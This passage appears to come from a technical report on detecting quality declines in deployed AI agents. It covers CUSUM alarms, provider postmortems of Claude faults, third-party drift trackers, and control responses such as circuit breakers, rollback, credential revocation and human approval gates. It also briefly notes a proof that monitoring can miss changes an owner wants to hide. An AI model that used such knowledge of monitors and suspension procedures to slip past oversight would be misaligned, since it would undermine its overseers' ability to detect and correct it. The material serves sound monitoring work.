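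Itkin found that the recurrent network with CUSUM saved 19.3 tokens compared with the linear classifier. A better score for each token accounted for 12.9 of those tokens, and adding up evidence over time accounted for 4.5. The remaining 1.9 were within the margin of error. An agent's grader supplies the score for each run, so improving a poor grader may speed up detection more than refining the detector.

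Monitoring within a run can also predict whether an agent will fail its current task. *CatchBench* (2026) tested this on 660 runs from tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, in which four agent models each attempted 165 tasks. A quarter of the way through a run, a monitor using its full set of signals ranked runs that would fail as riskier than runs that would succeed about 81% of the time. Using data from the whole run raised this only to 82%.

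Such a warning could stop one bad refund before it goes through, but it doesn't show whether bad refunds have become more common, which is what a CUSUM across runs tests for. Xie likewise distinguishes between whether an answer is good and whether the system's behaviour has changed. If the in-run monitor flags more runs than usual, a CUSUM on its flags could raise an alarm before the final grades arrive, as long as the monitor itself hasn't changed.

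### Tests around model and tool updates

When a team knows the date of an update, it can compare runs from before and after without monitoring continuously. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this for agents, and declares a regression if the pass rates differ by more than chance would explain and by at least a minimum amount that the team has chosen. If it finds no significant difference, it gives a pass only when there were enough runs to detect a decline of that size. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", so that the team doesn't treat a result from too few runs as evidence that the agent hasn't regressed.

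A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 157 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80%, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The team can run the tests before release, so users never encounter the failures. CUSUM is more useful for unannounced changes.

Overall pass rates can miss some of the damage an update causes. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) compared several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at particular risks revealed declines that did not show up in overall scores. The work was exploratory, but it supports having separate tests for the most harmful kinds of failure.

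Other experiments change a model deliberately and check whether an outsider can detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark of small changes and could detect a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest adjustment that further training makes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tried a similar test on fine-tuned models, on models with some parameters removed, and on live services. Such tests could help explain a CUSUM alarm that comes soon after a detected change, although they don't measure quality.

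*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) simulates tools that degrade without notice, without using a real agent. Healthy tools produced a warning sign on 2% of observations, and degraded tools on 30% to 99%, depending on the setting. The detector's estimated probability of a fault reached 90% after an average of 5.1 observations at the 30% setting and 1.0 at the 99% setting.

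These delays are short partly because each simulation began with an even chance that the tool was already degraded. At the weakest setting, one warning on the first observation raised that chance to 94%. The simulation also left out false alarms. A CUSUM that had to average 3,900 observations between false alarms would take roughly ten observations to detect the same fault.

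## What monitoring of deployed agents has shown

Nobody knows in advance when an agent in a live service will get worse, so a decline is usually confirmed only after someone has traced its cause. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which has published two accounts of faults that made its Claude models perform worse for users. In both cases, the company learned of the decline from user complaints.

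### Declines that a provider confirmed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One was a routing fault that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A conversation that had reached the wrong server usually stayed there, so some users were affected far more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

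A second fault corrupted the output, for example by putting Thai characters in English replies or obvious syntax errors in code. The third arose when Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each token and removed an old workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. The bug then sometimes caused the most probable next token to be dropped.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not investigate until late August. Its own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

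Even afterwards, it took time to establish the dates and which models were affected. The first public notice, quoted in Willison (2025), listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the models with the token-selection fault. Three days later, the incident log *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

Three more faults in spring 2026 led to six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the faults to changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to shorten long waits, because its tests showed only a slight loss of quality. On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an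 hour, to make them faster and cheaper to resume. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April, the company added an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Share of requests affected |
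|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Not published |
| Token selection | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Not published |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Not published |
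| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Not published |

Both accounts come from a single provider, which in each case credits users with helping to find the faults. Companies are most likely to publish such accounts after many people have complained, so these cases probably overrepresent noticeable declines.

### What a CUSUM could have caught

Anthropic doesn't publish how many requests it handles or how often the misrouted ones failed, so any estimate needs assumptions. If 10% of graded runs normally fail and half of the misrouted ones do, misrouting 0.8% of requests, the initial share, would raise the overall failure rate only from 10% to 10.3%. With 10,000 graded runs a day and one false alarm a year, a CUSUM designed for exactly this rise would need about 77,000 runs, or nearly eight days, to detect it.

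That would still have been weeks before the fix, but the calculation assumes that the baseline rate is known almost exactly. Even an estimate from 90,000 past runs has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a third of the change to be detected. Ordinary shifts in the mix of cases could also easily move the failure rate by more than 0.3 points. A CUSUM on the overall pass rate therefore probably would not have helped in early August.

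CUSUM monitoring would have done much better at the end of the month. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the failure rate would be 16.4%. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 20%, again with one false alarm a year, would detect this in about 600 runs, or under an hour and a half.

The team could also keep a separate score for each type of server. If the misrouted requests were the only ones graded on the long-input servers, there would be about 80 such runs a day in early August, and half would fail. A CUSUM with one false alarm a year would then need only about 24 runs, or seven hours, to detect the problem. But it is hard to know which split to make. Keeping separate scores for every server type, model and kind of task would produce many more false alarms, and the team can only split runs by details it recorded with each one.

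These estimates treat each request as a separate run, but an agent makes many requests in one run. If a coding task takes 20 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 15% of runs will include at least one misrouted request. Since conversations tended to stay on the wrong server, the real share of affected runs was probably smaller and the damage to each one greater. Without pass rates for those runs, we cannot calculate how far the overall pass rate fell.

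For the spring 2026 faults, the choice of tests mattered more than the detector. The lost-reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A CUSUM on a fixed suite that starts every task in a new session could not have detected it, but a live sample would have included the affected sessions. The word limits passed Anthropic's original evaluations, and more runs of the same tasks might not have revealed a problem. If the limits raised the failure rate from 10% to 13%, the detector from the earlier examples would have needed about 570 live runs to detect the change. That would have taken nearly six days at 100 runs a day, and Anthropic removed the limits after four days.

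### AI Stupid Level's detectors

Outsiders can also test a provider's models repeatedly and publish the results. The website AI Stupid Level does this for 25 models from six companies. According to its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, each model attempts each of seven coding tasks seven times every four hours, for a total of 294 attempts a day. Each model also completes four long reasoning sessions and nine tool-use tasks daily.

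The site gives each suite its own Page-Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM that uses the running average as its baseline. Each detector receives the suite's median score once a day. For coding and reasoning, the tolerance is 0.01 and the total must rise by 0.30 to raise an alarm. For tool use, the total must stay above 0.50 for three daily runs. A detector starts after ten days of results and restarts whenever the site changes the suite, so that a drop in scores caused by a harder test isn't mistaken for a decline in the model.

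The constants imply that scores run from 0 to 1. After 30 steady days, a fall of 0.10 in the coding score would raise an alarm on the fourth day, and a fall of 0.05 would raise one on the tenth. A fall of 0.02 would never raise an alarm, because the running average would catch up before the total reached 0.30. Day-to-day noise would shift these dates, but the detector is clearly designed to catch large declines.

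A faster check runs two small probes every hour and compares the latest results with the previous week's. It opens an incident if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and the difference is significant at the 1% level. The site tested this check by inserting 22 artificial drops from 100 to 50 into its past data. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of four hours, but drops that large are much easier to detect than the 3% drop that Anthropic found.

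AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) reports that, over 73 days of real data, its detectors raised seven alerts that no other evidence supported, or about one for every 190 days of monitoring a single model. The site recorded four switches by providers to a new model version in that period and linked none of them to a decline. According to the report, the share of declines the detectors would catch can't be estimated because there was no confirmed decline to test them on. The report doesn't count the seven alerts as definitely false, because a real decline can leave no other evidence.

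At that rate, 25 models would produce an unsupported alert about every eight days. In one snapshot from late 2026, all 75 detectors were active and none had fired. That is ordinary for a single day and doesn't rule out declines too small for the detectors to catch.

The same document gives a reason to be cautious about any detector that treats runs as independent. Across 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models, the standard deviation was 2.8 points within a day but 8.4 points across daily medians. If hourly scores varied independently around a fixed level, the daily medians would vary less than the hourly scores. AI Stupid Level notes that missing results or changes in the tasks could explain part of the gap. Either way, testing a model more often on the same day would do little to reduce the variation between days.

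### MarginLab's daily coding test

MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of software-repair problems. It calculates 95% confidence intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reports any significant difference. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes the weekly and monthly figures as steadier. If the runs are independent and the true pass rate is 57%, 95% of daily results will fall within about 14 percentage points of that rate, 95% of weekly results within about 5 and 95% of monthly results within about 2.5. A daily test at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year, half of them apparent declines, not counting those from the weekly and monthly tests.

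In late January 2026, the tracker reported a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. In a Hacker News discussion, one of the creators of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, argued that running 50 tasks once a day was too little and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. A member of the Claude Code team wrote at the time that a fault in the agent's software had lasted from 26 to 28 January. That doesn't confirm the tracker's alarm, because two days supply only 100 of a month's 1,500 runs. The fault could have lowered the monthly rate by four points only if nearly every run on those days had failed.

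The spring 2026 faults were a better test of the tracker. *Claude Regressions*, a weak, secondhand source, reports that MarginLab's average fell from 57% to 55%. If those figures are right, a drop that small could have been chance even over a month of runs, although Anthropic later confirmed that the product had got worse.

A CUSUM would do only a little better with so few runs. If the pass rate starts at 57% and the team accepts one false alarm a year, a CUSUM tuned to the exact size of the drop would take about 5 days to detect a fall to 47%, 20 days for a fall to 53% and 49 days for a fall to 55%. All the faults in Anthropic's two accounts were over within 35 days, at least for the main models.

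These estimates can be too pessimistic when the same tasks are repeated. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, always fails 15 and has an even chance on each of the other 15. Its average pass rate is 55%, but only the results on those last 15 tasks vary by chance. The daily rate then has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, compared with 7.0 if every task had a 55% chance of success. A tracker that estimates each task's pass rate could therefore set a lower threshold.

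Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the computers running a coding test can change scores by several percentage points. Moving a tracker to a different machine could therefore make an unchanged agent appear to decline.

Brown published a similar alarm in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. Claude Code's pass rate had fallen from a baseline of 65% to about 52%, which Brown called significant at the 5% level. A real fall of that size would be serious, and a CUSUM on 50 runs a day could detect it in about three days. But 95 daily tests at that level would produce about five significant results by chance, and no provider appears to have confirmed the fall. Brown also sells access to competing models, so he benefits commercially if readers believe that any single model may decline.

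### A private test suite

The company that runs an agent can test it on realistic tasks that outsiders don't have. *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (Barton) describes how the software company Datadog does this for an agent that investigates failures in computer systems. Before customers had access, the team added a feature that gave the agent the name of the service involved. The feature worked in a few internal tests but brought in irrelevant information in other cases, and the team noticed the problem only when staff began to see many failed investigations.

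Datadog now replays its whole collection of past incidents every week, with alerts for significant changes in performance. When staff tried a new reasoning strategy that had done well on a small subset, they immediately found a regression on the full set. Barton doesn't give the alert threshold or the number of false alarms, so readers can't tell from this account how reliable the alerts are.

Improving the tests also caused an apparent decline. The replayed incidents had contained mostly relevant information, which made them easier than real work. After the team added unrelated services and errors, the pass rate fell by about 11%, although the agent had not become worse. A CUSUM would need a new baseline after such a change.

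### agentstatus and its 1.1 million events

The largest published count of agent drift is in *The State of AI Agent Drift* (2026), by agentstatus, a company that sells monitoring. It covers more than 6,200 agents over 30 days and reports 1.1 million drops in answer correctness across 5,475 of them, or about 200 each. The data only weakly support its conclusions that drift is normal and that agents which drift tend to collapse.

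agentstatus compares each agent's current test result with that agent's average over the previous seven days and records an event when the result is significantly worse. The median event was a drop of 93 points out of 100. But if a test result is simply right or wrong, a single wrong answer from an agent that is usually right 93% of the time is also a drop of 93 points. An unchanged agent would record one of these "collapses" every time it made an ordinary mistake.

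The headline finding that 88% of agents drifted at least once has the same weakness. The report's daily totals imply about 1,000 tests per agent per month. If each wrong answer can count as a drift event, an agent that fails only one test in 500 has an 86% chance of recording at least one in a month.

Measured against the seven-day average, the drops also look more like repeated short failures than lasting decline, which makes it hard to believe that most agents "keep failing for weeks", as agentstatus puts it. If an agent fell from 100% to zero and stayed there, its average would start falling too. Drops of 93 points or more would occur only during the first half day, and after a week there would be no drop to record. Yet 98% of the agents with events had more than 100 of them, and the median drop over the month was 93 points. In at least half of the events, then, the agent had been right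 at least 93% of the time during the previous week.

Something probably changed at the end of March. The number of agents with events rose from 715 on 28 March to 5,455 the next day, while the number of tests rose by less than half. By 4 April, there was about one event for every five tests, more than a steady failure rate of 7% would explain. agentstatus found no major model release on 28 or 29 March and suspects a hidden change at a provider or an infrastructure failure. A change in its own tests, grader or detector could also affect thousands of unrelated agents overnight, and agentstatus doesn't rule this out.

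The number of alarms doesn't show how many real failures occurred, because 200 events could be 200 false alarms, one long failure recorded 200 times, or a mixture of the two. To tell these apart, agentstatus could retest a random sample of flagged agents, have people check the answers, and count all the events from one failure as a single episode. It could also monitor an openly available model on its own unchanged hardware. If that model had also produced a burst of events on 29 March, the monitoring system would almost certainly have been the cause.

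Small samples also cause problems for other detectors. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* tested several methods that compare new data with old data. One of these, the population stability index, often raised false alarms on small batches and was much more stable above about 200 samples. agentstatus uses a far smaller sample, since it compares an average with a single result.

### How often deployed agents drift

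The available figures differ too much to give a single rate. Anthropic confirmed six faults, and at least one was active on about 80 of the 259 days between the start of the first and the end of the last. This overstates how often a fault is usually active, because the period begins and ends with a fault, and most users encountered only some of the six.

AI Stupid Level linked no declines to version changes in 1,332 model-days. If its detectors and checks would catch every such decline, this would suggest a true rate below about one per 440 model-days, with 95% confidence. They could miss some, so the true rate could be higher. The earlier survey of 189 model endpoints found 37 suspected changes in just over four months, or roughly one per 600 endpoint-days, but it didn't measure whether the models got worse.

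Teams can reasonably expect occasional real declines, some lasting weeks, but not the near-constant drift that agentstatus reports. The time between real declines is very uncertain, but a threefold error in estimating it changes the best threshold by only about 1.1.

### Automatic responses in live services

AI Stupid Level comes closest to an automatic response. Its router, which chooses a model for each request, uses the same Page-Hinkley detectors. When a detector fires on a suite relevant to the user's routing mode, the router ranks that model below every model without an alert. This rule applies only to new requests, so ongoing conversations keep their model. If every available model has an alert, the router still picks the best of them. Users can turn the rule off.

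This response is mild because the router never suspends a model, and a false alarm only sends some requests to another model, which may be slightly worse or more expensive. At Anthropic, people investigated the complaints and decided to reverse the changes, and Datadog's alerts go to its staff. None of these accounts describes a CUSUM alarm that automatically suspended an agent or blocked a release.

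## How published designs turn an alarm into an action

Companies and researchers have published many designs for responding to an alarm, but few records of what happened when someone used one. The designs therefore show which responses people recommend, but not whether they work. The research behind them is also limited. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt with behaviour, and only 14 dealt with whether a validation still holds over time.

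Together, the designs describe six steps. An alarm goes off, a program saves the evidence, and the team re-evaluates the agent. If the tests confirm a decline, the team restricts the agent. A named person then decides how to respond, and the agent returns to full service after another check. No design covers every step in detail, and some restrict the agent before anyone has re-evaluated it.

### A CUSUM with two thresholds

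*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) builds a response around CUSUM for models that keep learning while in use, for example in lending or insurance. After each update, a program runs the model on a fixed set of inputs and measures how much its output probabilities have changed since the previous update. The program adds that amount, minus an allowance for ordinary learning, to the CUSUM score, which never goes below zero.

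In Nagaraj's design, when the score reaches the lower of two thresholds, the firm must test the model for 24 hours in shadow mode, which usually means the model processes real requests but its outputs have no effect. At the higher threshold, a person must sign off. Nagaraj suggests setting the lower threshold to give one false alarm per 250 business days, or about a year, but gives no figure for the higher one.

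This score rises whenever the outputs change, even if the model has improved, so a test is a sensible first response. A team that monitors a pass rate already knows the direction of the change but can still use the same two steps. Nagaraj tried the detector only on a simulated classifier with 24 parameters and did not test the responses. Nagaraj also proves that monitoring of this kind can't detect every small change that a dishonest owner wants to hide.

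Setting the length of a test in hours is a weakness because an agent with 100 runs a day produces only 100 shadow runs in 24 hours. If the team treats 16 or more failures as a sign of trouble, about 13% of agents that fail 20% of the time will still pass. It is better to set the number of runs and let the length of the test vary.

### Saving the evidence

Nagaraj's log entry holds the score, the time, several measures of how far the model has moved, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's contents. Each hash also depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry makes all the later hashes wrong. For a pass-rate alarm, a useful record would include the graded runs since the score was last at zero and the versions of the model, instructions, tools and grader.

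The program should save a snapshot of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations before it restricts the agent, because a restriction can destroy evidence. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, puts this snapshot before every other step.

The record also helps staff decide who should handle the alarm. In AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a drop in performance starts an automated investigation, unusual behaviour goes to a person, and a possible security problem is escalated immediately. AWS also advises teams to compare each anomaly's timing with recent deployments and to distinguish a change in the requests from a fall in output quality.

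The same guidance recommends collecting a baseline for two to four weeks and then updating it on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS argues that if the baseline is frozen at launch, every day will eventually be flagged as abnormal. But a moving baseline can hide a real decline, so a team should at least stop updating it while an alarm is open.

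### Confirming the alarm with 200 tests

In the running example, a CUSUM with its threshold at 5 raises a false alarm about every 3,900 runs, which is too often to suspend the agent each time. The team can instead respond to an alarm by running 200 fresh tests, and suspend the agent if 31 or more of them fail. If the tests are independent and the agent fails each one with probability $p$, the chance of suspension is

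$$P(X \ge 31) = \sum_{k=31}^{200} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k}.$$

In 200 tests, an unchanged agent, which fails 10% of the time, will fail about 20, with a standard deviation of 4.2. It has about a 1% chance of failing 31 or more, which would trigger a suspension. An agent that now fails 20% of the time will fail about 40, and the rule will suspend it about 96% of the time. At a failure rate of 15%, the rule will suspend the agent only about 45% of the time.

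The tests have to be fresh because the alarm went off after an unusually bad stretch of runs, and reusing those runs would count the same bad luck twice. The team should also fix the number of tests in advance. If it repeats the 200 tests until the agent passes, an agent that fails 15% of the time has a 91% chance of passing within three attempts.

In the earlier fleet of 200 agents, five out of six alarms were false, so 600 alarms would include 500 false ones and 100 real ones. The confirmation step would suspend about 5 unchanged agents and 96 that had declined, so about 95% of the suspensions would be justified. The other four agents that had declined would stay in service, where the CUSUM could raise another alarm.

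With this step, a false suspension happens about once in 400,000 runs, or once in 11 years at 100 runs a day. A second CUSUM threshold of 9.7, which the earlier cost calculation gave for suspension, has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about 196 runs to catch a rise to 20%. The lower threshold takes 90 runs, plus those the agent completes during the tests, or about 12 if the tests take three hours. The 200 tests therefore make suspension roughly twice as fast, provided they reveal the same problem that users are having.

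### When the tests miss the live problem

An agent can pass a fixed suite while still failing its users. Claude Code, for example, would have passed a suite of new sessions despite its lost-reasoning bug. The cut-off also has to match the agent's normal failure rate on the suite. A cut-off of 31 failures out of 200 is right only if the agent normally fails 10% of the tests. If it normally fails 1%, even seven failures would be strong evidence of a decline.

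One remedy is to draw the 200 tests from recent live requests and replay them in a sandbox, a copy of the surrounding systems where the agent's actions have no outside effect. The sample should come from all recent requests, not only those that failed, because failed requests tend to be hard and an unchanged agent would fail many of them again. The team also needs to know how often the agent used to fail requests of this kind.

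The team can also grade more of the live traffic. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the team normally grades 10% of them, grading every request would yield 200 new results in about five hours. This tests the agent on users' actual requests, but users keep receiving its mistakes in the meantime. If a live sample raised the alarm and the agent then passes the fixed suite, extra grading is the better way to decide whether the alarm was false.

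### Error budgets and circuit breakers

Some designs skip the re-evaluation and restrict the agent straight away. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents (2026) includes a package called agent_sre, where SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping online services running. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for the package, gives each agent an error budget, the share of failures that its target permits. An agent with a target of 99.5% has a budget of 0.5%. Once the agent has used up its budget, the software can stop new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off entirely, though by default it only sends an alert.

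An error budget counts failures and does not test whether the failure rate has changed. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 runs in the 30-day window and has a budget of 15 failures. If it fails at exactly the permitted rate, it has slightly more than an even chance of using up the budget. A team that stopped deployments whenever the budget ran out would do so about half the time for an agent that was meeting its target.

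The software also tracks a burn rate, the speed at which the agent is using its budget. A rate of 1 is meant to be exactly on target, a rate of 2 gives a warning, and a rate of 10 is critical. The printed formula mixes units by dividing the share of failed runs by the budget per second, which would give an agent exactly on target a burn rate of about 2.6 million. Dividing by the budget itself gives the intended figure, but small samples would still cause false warnings. At 100 runs a day, a single failure produces a burn rate of 2, so an agent on target would set off the warning on about 39% of days.

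Microsoft's circuit breaker is effectively a crude CUSUM. Each failure adds 1 to a counter, and each success subtracts 1, but the counter never goes below zero. When the counter reaches 5, the breaker opens and the agent receives no more calls. Because failures and successes have equal weight, the counter tends to rise only when the agent fails more than half the time.

| Failure rate | Circuit breaker (runs until it opens) | CUSUM with threshold 8 (runs until alarm) |
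|---|---|---|
| 10% (unchanged) | 83,000 | 81,000 |
| 20% | 2,265 | 158 |
| 100% | 5 | 12 |

The breaker detects an agent's complete collapse faster than CUSUM does, but it takes about 14 times as long to detect the decline in the running example. A team could use the breaker for outages and CUSUM for drift.

Under the draft specification, a person has to close the breaker again. The package also has a second breaker, described in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, that recovers by itself. In the tutorial's example, it waits 30 seconds, lets one call through, and returns the agent to service if that call succeeds. This works well after an outage, but an agent that fails 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing the trial, so the breaker would almost never keep it out for long.

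The tutorial's example program also counts a run as a success whenever the agent returns an answer without a software error, so a wrong answer would not trip the breaker. To use these rules against a falling pass rate, a team has to feed them marks from a grader.

### Rollback and deploy blocks

Before choosing a restriction, the team should run the same 200 tests on the current and previous versions to find out whether its own latest release caused the decline.

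| Current version | Previous version | Likely cause | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than baseline | Normal | The latest release | Roll back |
| Worse than baseline | Worse than baseline | A model provider, tool or data source | Repair or replace what changed |
| Normal | Normal | Different live requests, or a false alarm | Grade more live runs |

Rollback means returning to the previous version. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* makes rollback automatic when quality falls below a set level after a deployment, and recommends practising it every quarter. This is reasonable right after a release, because the release is the most likely cause of the drop, but rollback is unlikely to help weeks later. If the provider has changed the model, the old version of the agent will call the same changed model and fail in the same way. The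 old version may do worse if a tool has changed and only the newer version was adapted to it.

A deploy block can delay a fix as well as a bad release, so it needs an exception for fixes that have passed the tests.

AWS sorts changes to an agent into three risk tiers. Minor wording changes to instructions need only automated checks, while new tool connections also need a colleague's review. A new model or more autonomy needs approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. If an approver doesn't respond, AWS lets low-risk changes proceed automatically and sends riskier ones to a substitute.

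Approving small edits automatically keeps routine work moving, but a small edit can do harm, as the word limits in Claude Code did. Automatic approval should be off while an alarm is open, since each further edit makes the cause harder to find.

Staged release can limit the damage from a bad version, but only if each stage lasts long enough to reveal failures. In an example from Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the new version runs in shadow mode for an hour, receives 5% of the traffic for two hours and 25% for the next four, and then goes into full release. The software rolls back automatically if the burn rate exceeds 5, if the agent breaks any policy, or if costs look abnormal. At 100 runs a day, the new version would complete about nine runs before full release, and an agent that fails 20% of the time would have a 13% chance of passing all nine.

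### How approval changes the pass rate

AWS's three tiers govern changes to the agent, whereas approval routing applies to the agent's actions and takes far more of people's time. If an agent completes 100 runs a day with three actions each, and each approval decision takes a minute, reviewers will spend five hours a day on approvals. Most teams would have to limit approval routing to actions that are costly or hard to undo.

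Approval also changes the data that CUSUM receives. Suppose the agent's failure rate has risen to 20% and reviewers stop 80% of its bad actions. If the grader marks the final outcome, the measured failure rate is 4%, well below the baseline. The score would fall from 5 to zero in about 60 runs, and the alarm would seem to have cleared. Once the team removed the reviewers, users would again see a 20% failure rate.

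To avoid this, the grader should mark the action the agent proposed, before the reviewer's decision. The team can then keep running the CUSUM on the agent's own performance and report user outcomes separately. Reviewers' rejections are also useful marks, but only if the reviewers read what they approve.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, suggest monitoring reviewers for signs that review has become a formality. Their system records how long each decision takes, how often each reviewer rejects something, and how often the reviewer opens the evidence. The warning signs are approvals within seconds, unopened evidence, and a quarter without any rejections. Weber and Taneja designed these checks for people who approve new versions of an agent's procedures, but the checks would work equally well for people who approve its actions.

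### Suspending the agent

After the snapshot, AWS's procedure suspends the agent by revoking its credentials, using a rule that denies every request. Stopping the agent's program isn't enough, according to AWS, because the program can be restarted with the same permissions. The procedure then notifies the systems that depend on the agent so they can switch to a fallback. AWS wants this to happen automatically within minutes and recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter.

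The procedure is mainly a security measure, for an agent that may be reading data it shouldn't or acting for an attacker. AWS also suggests alarms on evaluation scores, as an early warning alongside measures such as the number of database requests. Responding within minutes matters a great deal when an agent is leaking customer records, but there is usually time to run 200 tests before responding to a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%.

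Weber and Taneja propose that reducing an agent's autonomy should never need permission, but increasing it should. In their system, an agent turns a repeated task into a fast script and keeps its slower method, reasoning through each step, as a fallback. A drift detector or a person can withdraw the script at any time, which returns the work to the slower method, but only a person can approve a script for use.

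This rule makes sense when a mistaken restriction does little harm. The design's fallback handles some requests every day, which keeps it in working order, and the system checks that it still runs before letting a script take over. Many agents have no such fallback. If an agent is the only thing answering customers at night, suspending it by mistake leaves them without a reply. For an agent like that, the team should either prepare a fallback before letting a program suspend it, or let the program reduce its permissions and leave full suspension to a named person on duty.

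Suspending the agent also stops the live stream of results, so the score can't reflect an unannounced fix by a provider. Slowing the agent down only delays detection. If its traffic falls from 100 runs a day to 10, a CUSUM needs ten times as many days to detect a change.

### Returning to service

Restoring an agent should require stronger evidence than a lack of evidence against it. If the team reuses the earlier rule and restores any agent with 30 or fewer failures out of 200, it will restore more than half of the agents that still fail 15% of the time. With a stricter limit of 25 failures, it will restore about 90% of fully repaired agents, 19% of those that fail 15% of the time, and fewer than 1% of those that fail 20% of the time. The remaining 10% or so of repaired agents will have to wait for further investigation.

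Shadow runs can supply those 200 results from current requests. They work well when the agent produces a single answer, which the team can grade against what the fallback did. They reflect real use less accurately on longer tasks, because the agent's actions are not carried out. If the agent proposes to cancel an order but nothing happens, its next step starts from a situation that would not exist in real use. Customers also reply to the fallback's messages, not the agent's. For such tasks, the team needs a sandbox or a trial with real users.

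Weber and Taneja require both a trial and a review of a new script. The script runs in shadow mode, then handles a share of live traffic alongside the existing method, and must not perform worse than that method by more than a preset margin. A reviewer then decides from a readable summary of the proposed change. AWS goes further and requires several people to authorise the return of an isolated agent, so that one person under pressure can't bring it back too early.

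During a live trial, the CUSUM can restart at half its threshold, as described earlier. If the agent still fails 20% of its runs after the repair, the alarm comes after about 56 runs, of which about 11 will have failed. Sending the agent only 10% of its normal traffic spreads those failures over nearly six days but doesn't reduce their number.

A small trial is more useful when grades arrive late. If customers take a week to report a bad refund, an agent at full traffic completes 700 runs before the first reports arrive, and about 140 of them fail. At 10% of the traffic, about 14 would fail. A small trial also gives staff time to react if the agent does something worse than its usual mistakes.

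The person who approves the return should record why, because the reason determines where the score restarts. If the team accepts the lower pass rate, it should openly set a new baseline instead of resetting the score after each alarm.

### Audits by schedule or at random

A team can also re-evaluate an agent without waiting for an alarm. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes this for agents that spend money or sign contracts. An agent earns a level of permission by passing tests, and its test scores $\hat{R}$ then lose value with time:

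$$R_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}\,\hat{R},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the tests and $\lambda$ sets the speed of the decay. If an agent scored 0.9, needs 0.8 for its level and loses about 1% a day, its permission lapses after 12 days unless it passes new tests. Baxi describes this decay as slow at first and faster later, but an exponential formula does the reverse.

Agents also face random audits, which become more likely the longer they go without one. An agent that fails an audit drops immediately to the level that matches its new scores. Any change to an agent's model or software cancels its certificate.

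Alarm-triggered testing finds a sudden decline much sooner than scheduled testing with the same number of tests. In the running example, false alarms trigger 200 tests about every 39 days. If a team instead ran 200 tests on a fixed 39-day schedule, a decline would last almost 20 days on average before the next audit. CUSUM would detect a rise in the failure rate to 20% in about one day.

Audits don't depend on the alarm, so they can reveal that the live grader has become too lenient or that the monitoring program has stopped working. They also cover tasks that rarely come up in live use. A team with a CUSUM could reasonably add an audit every few months, with people checking some of the grades.

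### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring and correction legal duties for some agents. Its rules for high-risk systems apply to many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct the system immediately, or to withdraw, disable or recall it as appropriate.

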